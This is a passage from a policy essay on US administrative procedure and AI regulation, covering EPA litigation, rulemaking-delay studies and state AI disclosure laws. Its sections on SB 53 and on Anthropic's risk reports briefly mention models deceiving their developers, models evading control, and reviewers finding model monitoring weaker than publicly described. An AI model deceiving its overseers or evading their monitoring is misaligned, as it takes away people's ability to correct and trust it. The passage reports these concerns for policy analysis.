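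EPA could still lose. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, argue that the agency is repeating positions the Supreme Court rejected in 2007, when the Court called American vehicles' contribution to greenhouse gas levels "meaningful". They add that EPA's legal argument still depends on the scientific conclusion that vehicle emissions are too small to matter.

EPA may also have broken a disclosure duty. Its futility argument uses its own analysis and climate modeling that arrived in the comments. In April, 24 state attorneys general and a group of health and environmental organizations petitioned the agency to reconsider because it had done technical analysis after comments closed. They had to go to EPA first because the Clean Air Act lets a court hear only objections raised during the comment period and requires later ones to go to the agency by petition. The petitioners,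 who want to save a rule, are making the same kind of complaint that the airlines made about the Rupp study.

It has also slowed the lawsuit. In July, many of the challengers asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the case for 30 days because of the new analysis. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, calls that reason "beyond trivial" in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, also from July, he suspects that such motions are really meant to keep the case from the Supreme Court until a new president can take office in 2029. The court had already ordered in April that it would settle preliminary motions before scheduling briefs on whether the repeal is lawful. By mid-August it had still not scheduled those briefs, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), and in September Earthjustice's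 *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026) still described the case as ongoing.

Menton may be right about the motive, but a pause also has a disadvantage for the challengers, since the repeal stays in force while they wait. Courts took the same kind of objection seriously when companies raised it over asbestos and baggage fees, and anyone who accepts those rulings has to accept that environmental groups may rely on them too.

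### The argument that agencies face too few barriers

Critics of regulation have tried since 2011 to add stricter duties to the APA through the Regulatory Accountability Act. The 2011 version would have required trial-like hearings for the costliest rules and let outsiders challenge proposed rules under the Information Quality Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview and Analysis of H.R. 3010* (2012). The American Bar Association's administrative law section supported many of the bill's provisions and opposed many others.

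Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Heidi Heitkamp, a Democrat, introduced a milder Senate version in 2017. Law professor Walker (2017) defended it as a modernization based largely on American Bar Association proposals. It would have required agencies to publish every study and model behind a rule by the time they proposed it, and to allow a minimum comment period. For the most costly rules, agencies would also have had to plan a later check on whether the rule worked.

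Walker argues that judges have written most of modern administrative procedure because Congress has not. One example is the duty to disclose data, which Brett Kavanaugh, as an appeals judge, wrote "cannot be squared with the text" of the APA, even if it might make sense as policy. Because this duty rests only on court decisions, it could disappear when the judges change, and both airlines and environmental groups depend on it.

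Walker also shows that agencies often avoid the existing steps. Between 2003 and 2010 they issued 35 percent of major rules without first taking comments, and in about a third of those cases they did not ask for comments afterwards either. The 2017 bill would have let an agency act first where it had good cause. The rule would then have lapsed if the agency did not withdraw it, start the normal procedure or adopt a final version within 180 days.

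Richard Pierce, who blames the courts for ossification, was the bill's best-known critic on the other side. He nevertheless called it "a good effort, with one glaring flaw", which was its requirement of formal hearings on disputed facts in major rules. Senator James Lankford's current version, S. 1708, drops the hearings and adds a second comment period in which people can answer one another's comments. It has no Democratic co-sponsors. *Who Opposes the (Revised) Regulatory Accountability Act?*, a defense of the bill published by the Yale Journal on Regulation in January 2026, describes this lack of Democratic co-sponsors as puzzling, since the bill applies equally to regulation and deregulation.

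Supporters of such bills claim that more procedure produces better rules. Much of their evidence comes from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, whose evaluators score the economic analysis behind major rules from 0 to 5 on a dozen criteria. On four central questions, average scores over five years fell between 2 and 3, which the center calls "seriously incomplete". Ellig (2015), who worked on the scores, told a Senate committee that agencies often seem to write these analyses to justify decisions they have already made. McLaughlin told the Senate Judiciary Committee that when agencies rush rules, for example to meet a statutory deadline, the rules are on average less well considered.

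The Mercatus Center also found that agencies that first asked the public for data, consulted state governments or took comments on an earlier draft produced more thorough analysis and better explained how it had affected their decisions. Agencies that committed to a public hearing also gave fuller explanations. The center's *Regulation Should Be Smarter, Not Necessarily Faster* cites these findings as support for requiring such steps by law.

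However, these agencies chose the extra steps, and agencies that volunteer for more consultation may already have been working carefully. Forcing the same steps on a reluctant agency might only produce longer documents. The evaluators also do not judge whether the analysis reached the right answer, so a high score does not show that a rule did more good. McLaughlin's point is about haste, and an agency that no longer had to answer every minor objection might have more time for the important ones.

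There is better evidence that court review improves analysis. After losing a rule in court, the Securities and Exchange Commission gave its economists a larger role in writing rules, and the quality of its analysis rose measurably. Hackbarth reports this for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for regulated companies, but the finding is Ellig's, and it covers only one agency.

Ellig and Baxter argue in *Patience is still a virtue in the regulatory process* that people who worry about lost rules assume agencies already know which rules are worth having, which nobody can know before doing the analysis. An example in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Process in Dire Need of Reform* (2018) fits their point. The Food and Drug Administration required food producers to plan against deliberate contamination, at a cost of at least $280 million a year, and cited three incidents that had all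 happened after the food left the processing stage the rule covers.

Glicksman (2013), testifying against added procedure, replied by pointing to the results of existing rules. EPA estimates that the benefits of the Clean Air Act exceed its costs by 25 to 1, and Glicksman argued that the BP oil spill cost far more than rules to prevent it would have. Critics can discount EPA's estimates of its own success, but if typical protective rules return anything near that much, a year's delay can cost more than most improvements in analysis would save. The case for more procedure is much stronger for rules whose costs and benefits are close, like the airline fee rule, than for rules meant to prevent a large harm.

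Shapiro and Moran (2016), in *Regulatory Reform Since the APA*, doubt that such bills would change much either way. They conclude that procedural reforms will have minimal effects on the substance of regulation as long as the reforms need the cooperation of politicians who favor strong rules.

### A regulator with the power to stop a model

The accountability argument is especially strong for AI. The evidence is new, so a regulator will sometimes be wrong. Frontier developers know more about their models than any agency does, and the largest might welcome requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. Presidents have also had more control over regulatory agencies since the Supreme Court's decision of June 2026. Suppose an agency ordered a company to withdraw a model because it might help someone build a weapon, but the real reason was that the model gave unflattering answers about the president.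 If the agency did not have to explain its order, the company would have little to contest. Under *Chenery*, the agency would have to defend the order on the grounds it gave at the time, and judges could ask why it had left equally capable models alone.

Such an order should also be easier to justify than a rule, because the agency would have to show only that one model was dangerous, as in a car recall. But recalls did little measurable good for auto safety, so an AI regulator that relied on orders alone might be accountable without making the public much safer.

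An agency that found a dangerous model might also need to act before it could write a full explanation. The 2017 bill would allow this by letting agencies act first and take comments later, and the 180-day limit would keep an emergency measure from becoming permanent by neglect. But the limit would also let new leaders end a measure they disliked by doing nothing for six months.

People who want higher barriers can point out that AI changes faster than rules do. The law professor Aaron Nielson, whom the Cato article discusses, calls rules "sticky" because the procedures that make them hard to issue also make them hard to remove. A computing threshold that identifies dangerous models today might catch harmless ones in three years, which is a reason to set it carefully. But the same procedures would also slow the correction. If an agency needs four years to set a threshold and four more to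 change it, strict duties may prevent some errors but make others last longer.

Both lines of defense are weakest on what the duties protect. The Cato article concludes that procedures strengthen whatever regulatory status quo exists. Cars and air pollution have decades of rules, and a duty to explain repeals helps keep them. Frontier AI has no comparable body of federal safety rules, so the same duty mainly makes it harder to adopt them. An administration that opposed AI regulation would have little to repeal and could decline to act, which courts hardly review. In a field that starts without rules, treating regulation and deregulation equally therefore favors opponents of regulation, though defenders of the Regulatory Accountability Act cite this equal treatment as a sign of its fairness.

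Shapiro's proposal to demand reasons for inaction would answer part of this objection. *Massachusetts v. EPA* shows that courts can enforce such a demand when a statute says what an agency must do once it finds a danger. But the remedy is slow, since EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles in 2003 and did not issue its first standards until 2010. A frontier developer would release many generations of models in that time.

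## The case for placing disclosure duties on AI developers

While critics and defenders of explanation duties disagree about how much an agency should have to explain before it regulates, others argue that the law should make AI developers disclose evidence about their models. To regulate a frontier model, an agency needs to know what the model can do, how its developer tested it and what has gone wrong, and the developer holds nearly all of that information. Disclosure would let an agency build its case on better evidence, and the public would learn something even if no agency ever wrote a rule.

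This approach also avoids the procedures that slowed the asbestos ban. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs agencies, not legislatures, so a company cannot overturn a state statute by showing that lawmakers ignored a comment or relied on an undisclosed study.

### The reasoning of the California report

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. He also asked three academics to advise California on governing AI, and the following June their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish what they know about their models and outsiders check it.

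Much of the case for disclosure duties rests on the history of industries that hid what they knew. Tobacco companies publicly stressed uncertainty about the harms of smoking, though their own research had confirmed them. Between 63 and 83 percent of the global warming projections by ExxonMobil's researchers proved accurate, yet the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments responded late partly because the companies had evidence that officials lacked.

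Secrecy only partly explains why change came slowly with tobacco. By 1964 the Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer, and large changes still took decades. But researchers could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers without the companies' help, while outsiders can't study a model that an AI developer uses only internally unless the developer agrees. The argument for forced disclosure is therefore stronger for AI than for cigarettes.

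Developers had not disclosed much on their own. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani helped create, scored major developers on what they published about their models. They averaged 47 percent on risks, 31 percent on what they did to reduce those risks, and 15 percent on the models' effects after release. Because the index measures only whether a company publishes information, a company can score well by publishing reassuring claims that are wrong.

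Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat disclosure as necessary but insufficient. Developers do not fully understand their own models, and they have commercial reasons to play down problems. The working group also wanted outside evaluators to test models, and wanted them legally protected because many companies' terms of service forbid safety research without the company's approval. It recommended whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harms after release as well.

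### What California, New York and Illinois require

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help building a biological weapon and a model evading its developer's control.

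A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, decides when a risk is too high, and protects its models from theft. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and gives the office in writing.

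A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law, though the office must start publishing anonymized summaries in 2027.

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Only the state attorney general can sue for violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

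New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended, largely follows SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to publish frameworks and model reports and to report incidents, and it allows redactions.

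A narrow definition of an incident can exclude serious failures. Most of the incidents SB 53 lists involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Anthropic searched the conversations afterwards and found no clearly concerning misuse, so SB 53 probably did not require an incident report. The company disclosed the failure anyway, in a risk report, and raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed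 in February.

### The First Amendment objection

Companies can invoke the First Amendment against laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. Courts apply one of three tests to a disclosure law, and the choice of test often determines whether the law survives. Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that regulate speech by its content, and few laws survive it. Commercial speech, such as advertising, usually gets an intermediate test, which requires the government to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest. The easiest test for the government to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service on sale, provided the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

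*National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* is the leading defeat for a federal disclosure rule. In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make companies investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of Congo. Under the SEC's rule, a company that could not rule this out had to state, in its filing and on its website, that the products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". In 2014 the D.C. Circuit rejected the manufacturers' APA arguments but struck down the required statement under the First Amendment. Judge Randolph wrote that it made a company "confess blood on its hands".

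The panel reheard the case in 2015 and reached the same result by two votes to one, holding that the *Zauderer* test covers advertising and product labels but not reports like these. That judgment is final, and companies still file reports about their minerals without the statement. In 2017, however, SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the most detailed part of the report, so the loss over one phrase weakened more of the rule.

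The second case concerned a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny and held that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that the requirement made companies give their opinions on contested political questions, not simply describe a product. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law, but the duty to post terms of service remained in force.

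The lawsuit closest to AI safety is still open. California's AB 2013, which took effect on the same day as SB 53, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued before the law took effect. It argues that the law forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires (Sokhansanj 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). It also makes a claim under the Fourteenth Amendment (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*).

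In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law, which xAI had challenged under the First Amendment. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, he reasoned that the law covers commercial speech because it helps people choose between companies' models. But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its claim. LawAI, a legal research institute, says he reviewed the law more strictly than courts have traditionally reviewed disclosure rules.

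xAI appealed. In July, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California's attorney general called the required information "classic commercial speech". Among the law's supporters is an institute that exists to defend free expression. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), its lawyers argue that transparency laws can break the hold that large technology companies have over information about their own systems. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from an advocacy group, said in the summer that it expected the Ninth Circuit's opinion later in the year.

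SB 53 lies somewhere between the two California laws. A summary of test results is factual and concerns a product, much like a summary of training data. A framework that explains when a risk becomes unacceptable is closer to the reports in *X Corp.*, since developers and their critics disagree about when that happens. But the statute itself defines catastrophic risk and lets each company set its own thresholds, so a developer does not have to adopt the state's opinion or a damaging label. The model reports and incident reports look reasonably safe. The framework is at more risk if the Ninth Circuit reads *X Corp.* broadly.

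An agency cannot raise this objection to a duty that Congress has placed on it, because the First Amendment protects speakers from the government. Moving a disclosure duty from an agency to a firm therefore allows a legal challenge that was not available before. It also brings back part of the burden of justification that a legislature avoids by acting directly. If a court applies intermediate or strict scrutiny, the state has to show that the danger is real and that disclosure will help, and SB 53's defenders would need evidence for both.

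### What companies can redact

A company can comply with a disclosure law and still remove the most useful parts from what it publishes. Outsiders rarely learn how much this matters because they see only the public version. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has seen both the full and public versions of some documents.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used the internal version of the August report to examine the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version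 led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A member of the public who read the August report carefully would therefore have formed too favorable a view of a central safeguard. METR's review had limits too, since it relied on the report alone and METR describes the work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, so the public learned METR's conclusion, though not the examples behind it.

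The next review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), involved more redaction. METR had extensive access to the company's data on how far AI was speeding up its research, but Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Commercial interest would be enough to explain that choice, but safety could also justify it, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help every competitor do so.

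The two versions of the August report also differed on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said that AI had made the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible" the true figure was higher. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only someone who has read both versions of a document can notice a gap between them, and the law gives outside evaluators no right to read both.

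Redaction does less harm when an independent reader can report on it. METR negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. SB 53 requires developers to describe their own redactions but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the descriptions are fair. A legislature could require developers to give independent reviewers the rights METR negotiated.

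Redaction need not be heavy, either. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions.

Agencies withhold information too, since the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, but courts restrict them more tightly. An agency that bases a rule on critical data generally has to reveal the data in time for comment, while a developer under SB 53 has no such duty. This difference could hurt an agency that obtained a developer's full test results in confidence and wrote a rule that relied on them. The agency would have to publish material the developer calls a trade secret or defend the rule without its best evidence. A company that had insisted on secrecy could then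 sue the agency for disclosing too little.

### Whether disclosure takes the place of rules

Critics who want binding safety standards fear that a disclosure law would let politicians claim they have acted. They can cite the first cigarette warning as a precedent. Bommasani and colleagues recount that tobacco companies lobbied for a one-line package warning that smoking may be hazardous and fought stronger warnings. The 1965 law that required the line also barred states from requiring any other health statement on packages. The FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill that would preempt state laws, raises a similar worry.

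California and New York have both dropped proposed bans on releasing dangerous AI models. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but its successor, SB 53, contains no such ban. The New York legislature passed a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act, but the version Governor Hochul agreed to sign left it out.

Supporters of SB 53 can answer that Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill, so the disclosure law did not replace anything that was going to take effect. This argument is weaker in New York, where both chambers had passed the ban, although Hochul could have vetoed the whole bill.

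A stronger reply is that SB 53 does contain a substantive rule, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, but the company decides what the framework says. Anthropic has a voluntary safety policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework" written to satisfy SB 53. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the second document is weaker and contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. SB 53 requires a framework to address internal use but does not specify what the company must promise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility and said the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

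Companies can also lower their own standards. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons changed from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the August report, its models may meet the first description but do not meet the second. Critics know about the change because Anthropic published it, which is some evidence that disclosure works, although publicity did not stop the company from making the change.

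The alternative, binding rules, would run into the problems described in earlier sections. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a system in which developers would need a government license to train or release a model. They think it would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, although courts are likely to treat the algorithms behind a model as protected speech. The largest obstacle they find is rulemaking procedure, which may be too slow for such a fast-changing technology. Congress would also have to pass a new statute first, because judges are reluctant to read such broad power into an old one.

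Disclosure laws can take effect years before a licensing system could, and the reports they produce would give a later regulator the evidence it needs. But lawmakers might not use that evidence, and it is unclear how much of it they should demand before going further. A legislature might also be tempted to stop at disclosure, because a disclosure duty on a firm offers some protection by itself. This risk has no close parallel among duties on agencies, since making EPA explain an asbestos ban does not protect workers unless the ban itself takes effect.

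### How officials can postpone a disclosure duty

In 2024, the EPA issued a rule requiring chemical manufacturers and oil refiners to hand over any unpublished health and safety studies they held on 16 chemicals, including vinyl chloride and benzene. The agency was considering tighter limits on all 16. The rule did not require new tests. In 2026, under a new administration, the EPA extended the deadline by a year to May 2027 while it decided whether to revise the rule.

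The New Lede's *EPA delays reporting requirements for health-harming chemicals* reports that EPA justified the delay by citing "legitimate concerns" from industry about the rule's cost and scope, along with executive orders on deregulation. The American Petroleum Institute argued that EPA could not require reports before deciding how to change the rule. Most of the dozens of comments EPA received opposed the delay, and 49 health and environmental groups said in a joint comment that the public had a right to know about the harms. EPA replied that no relevant data would be lost, because companies still had to keep their records.

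That reply doesn't address timing. EPA had already begun evaluating the risks of some of these chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires it to use "reasonably available" information, and Jonathan Kalmuss-Katz, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, argues that studies in companies' files are reasonably available and that the extension is unlawful. If EPA finishes an evaluation without those studies, the evaluation will be weaker, and a manufacturer could later use its own unreported data to attack it.

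EPA had to take comments and explain its decision, but this did not prevent the delay. EPA followed the procedure, unlike the agencies whose postponements courts blocked during the first Trump administration, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not require an agency to do what most commenters want.

Regulators also fall behind on their duties, often without any formal decision. A 2023 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that EPA met its 90-day deadline for reviewing new chemicals less than 10 percent of the time, according to The New Lede. A manufacturer waiting for permission to sell a new chemical loses money when EPA is late, so it has a reason to press the agency. But every month of delay benefits a manufacturer that has to hand over damaging studies, and the people exposed to the chemical may not know the studies exist.

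The state AI laws are better protected against this than EPA's rule was, because the legislatures wrote the main duties and dates into the statutes. A governor who disliked SB 53 could not push back its deadlines by regulation. Legislators can still delay these laws, as Colorado's did in August 2025 when they moved the start of the state's AI discrimination law from February to June 2026. A new attorney general could also decline to sue, and SB 53 lets nobody else enforce those duties.

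## How long rules take, and whether explanation duties are the cause

EPA spent ten years on its first asbestos ban, and the Department of Transportation spent eighteen months on the airline fee rule. Neither case shows how long rules usually take or what slows them. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness*, points out that scholars picked their case studies ad hoc, so the rules they describe may be unusual. Studying a single slow rule also doesn't reveal what delayed it. If a rule went through White House review and took six years, the delay may have come from the review, a dispute inside the agency, or doubt about the right policy.

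Most researchers who have timed large numbers of rules find that the typical rule goes from proposal to final version within two years. Defenders of the ossification claim largely accept this but reply that it misses the few rules that matter. Much of the dispute is about which rules to count and when to start timing them.

### Interior Department rules, 1950 to 1990

Yackee and Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), compared rules from before and after the courts tightened their review. They searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, for every rule the Interior Department proposed for comment between 1950 and 1990, and matched the proposals to 2,718 final rules. Interior suited the comparison because its main agencies existed throughout, whereas EPA and OSHA date from 1970. They split the period at the end of 1975 because McGarity and others date ossification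 to the second half of the 1970s.

Interior proposed 54 percent more rules a year after 1975 than in the previous two decades, and it finished about 88 percent of them, almost the same share as before. The Yackees also counted the department's orders, press releases and rules issued without comment, and found no sign that officials had turned to these instead. But most of the increase in proposals came from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had to carry out the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The department could therefore keep up with new work from Congress, but procedure may still have made rulemaking harder.

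The Interior Department's rules took longer after 1976. Before then, about 80 percent of the proposals that became rules did so within 200 days, and afterwards only about 40 percent did. The time the department needed to finish 90 percent of its rules rose from one year to two. The Yackees call this the strongest evidence of ossification in their data, but they think two years is tolerable. They follow McGarity, who treated one to two years as normal for the Federal Trade Commission in the 1960s and five years as a sign of trouble. Only 17 of Interior's rules took five years or more, and none took ten.

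They also suggest that the public benefited from the extra time. Between the two periods, the average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In a 1959 rule, the Park Service wrote only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", so readers could not tell whether anyone had commented. In 1986, it spent nearly 6,000 words summarizing and answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in a Washington park. Explanations and delays both grew, as the ossification claim predicts, though the Yackees count the longer explanations as a benefit.

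State agencies face many of the same constraints as federal agencies. Yackee and Yackee (2025), *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders in all fifty states. The leaders' answers suggest that state agencies issue many rules quickly, and the Yackees conclude that fears about procedural oversight may be exaggerated. This evidence is weaker than dated documents because the leaders were describing their own agencies' performance.

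### The rules that averages hide

Pierce responded to the 2012 study in the same law review issue. He praised its data but rejected its conclusion, because most of the rules a department issues are ones that nobody fights over.

Median and mean times can hide delays in contested rules. Suppose an agency issues 100 rules, of which 90 are routine and take one year each, and ten are contested and take eight years each. The median, which is the time taken by the middle rule when they are ordered by duration, is one year, and the mean is 1.7 years. If the contested rules slowed to sixteen years each, the median would still be one year and the mean would rise only to 2.5. If the agency gave up on contested rules altogether, the mean would fall to one year and the agency would look faster.

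The Cato Institute met part of this objection by leaving out small rules. It examined 361 rules issued between 2005 and 2014, each with an economic effect of at least $100 million. It measured the time from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, a list of rules in progress that agencies publish twice a year, to publication of the final rule. The median was 401 days, excluding time spent in court. Another 22 days or so of delay would make little difference, and removing the 22 rules that agencies issued without a proposal raises the median only to 440 days.

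Six of the 361 large rules took more than ten years and another 34 took more than five, together about one in nine. Pierce's claim is about these slow rules, although the Cato Institute calls them outliers and says that focusing on them gives a misleading impression. Slow rules were also concentrated in certain agencies. The median rule took just over a year at the office that runs Medicare and two and a half years at EPA's air office, while OSHA finished only four rules in the decade, averaging ten years each.

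Means and medians differ here too. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, a 2016 post on an environmental law blog, reports a study by the consumer group Public Citizen that found economically significant rules took about two and a half years on average, also counted from the first listing in the agenda, and almost four years at EPA. The overall mean is more than twice the median, as would happen if a small number of rules were very slow, though the two samples may differ.

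OSHA is the best-documented slow agency. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the significant standards OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years, and more than seven years on average. A quarter took ten years or more, and OSHA needed about 50 percent longer than EPA, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that several construction cranes toppled and killed people during the nearly ten years OSHA spent on crane safety rules.

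Some large rules move quickly, however. Johnson's *Ossification's demise?* tested the ossification literature's claims on rules that EPA finished between 2001 and 2005. EPA took a year and a half to two years on average from proposal to final rule, well below the three to five years that many articles gave as normal. It finished economically significant rules faster than rules the White House did not review, but fewer than one EPA rule in a hundred was economically significant, so this comparison rests on a small group.

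In a footnote to his 2013 Senate testimony, McGarity answered the empirical studies by limiting his claim to "high stakes" rules, a narrower class than large rules. He describes these partly as rules that companies will spend heavily to fight. If researchers sorted rules that way, slow rules would fall into the group partly by definition. A fair test would classify rules by their stakes before measuring how long they took.

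### Time before the proposal, and rules never begun

The Interior study and Johnson's both measure from the proposal, by which time an agency may have done most of its work. Pierce cites research by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, who traced 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution back to their beginnings. EPA spent four years on average preparing a proposal and another year and a half finishing the rule. It then kept revising many of the rules for years in response to petitions and lawsuits. Pierce argues that the courts' disclosure requirements cause the long preparation by pushing agencies to settle a rule before they propose it.

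Pierce then applied EPA's ratio to Interior and concluded that most of its rules took six to eight years in all. That goes too far, because Interior finished about 65 percent of its later rules within a year of proposing them and 90 percent within two. At EPA's ratio, a rule finished a year after its proposal would take less than four years in all. There is also little reason to expect the same ratio for a pollution limit and a rule about signs in a park. But Pierce is right that the time before a proposal could be long, and Johnson agrees that White House review probably adds to it.

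Pierce's objection to the Yackees' use of the mid-1970s as a dividing line is less convincing. He argues that courts had already burdened rulemaking before then, and that Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 freed it from some hearings. If so, Interior's rules should have become a little faster after 1975, other things being equal, but they became much slower. Pierce calls the difference the Yackees found "relatively small", which understates the best evidence they offer for his side. He would rather compare rules from before and after 1906, when Congress first gave an agency mandatory procedures and told courts to review its decisions. But the federal government has changed so much since then that this comparison could hardly isolate the effect of procedure.

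Datasets of rules leave out those an agency never begins. In 2012, a witness described one such rule to the Senate HELP Committee, which handles labor matters. After explosions of combustible dust killed workers at several plants, the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, recommended that OSHA write a rule. Two years later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 people. Nearly six years after the recommendation, OSHA still had no rule. A study of finished rules would miss this case, so OSHA's average time to finish a rule would look shorter than if it had finished this one late.

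Statutory deadlines can help identify such rules, because Congress lists what it wants before an agency writes anything. Pierce cites a 1985 study that found EPA had met only 17 percent of the 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act. He thinks Congress is entitled to decide how long is too long, and that ossification is serious by that measure. But Congress sometimes sets deadlines that no agency could meet. Yackee and Yackee give the example of Interior's office for surface mining, which had very little time to build a complicated system of state and federal regulation. McGarity told them in conversation that rulemaking should be compared with how well it ought to work, not with how it worked in the past. They doubt that anyone can test the ossification claim in that form.

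### Rules that skip the procedure

If explanation duties slow agencies down, officials have a reason to avoid them. Raso's *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures* measures how often they do, using rules that agencies listed in the Unified Agenda between 1995 and 2012. Agencies exempted 52 percent of rules from notice and comment, more than 92 percent from the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which requires an analysis of the effect on small businesses, and more than 99 percent from a 1995 law that requires an assessment of costs to companies and to state and local governments. Exemptions were less common where the risk of a lawsuit was higher. People sue fairly often over missing notice and comment but rarely over the other two requirements.

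Raso concludes that scholars have overstated the burden of these procedures, since they cannot slow rules issued without them. He adds that this also weakens the case for the procedures, because they do less to hold agencies to account than people suppose. His figures count every exemption, including lawful ones, and many of the exempted rules may have been too minor for anyone to mind the omission.

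Another reading is that agencies skip notice and comment because it is burdensome. *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O'Connell, 2007) examined the same agenda from 1983 to 2003. Agencies still did a great deal of ordinary rulemaking, and O'Connell concluded that the system was not significantly ossified. But they also issued more and more rules without first asking for comments, which she took as a sign that notice and comment is a significant burden. Agencies that don't want stricter rules also skip it. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, includes final rules without notice among the actions it tracked at six agencies in the first months of the second Trump administration.

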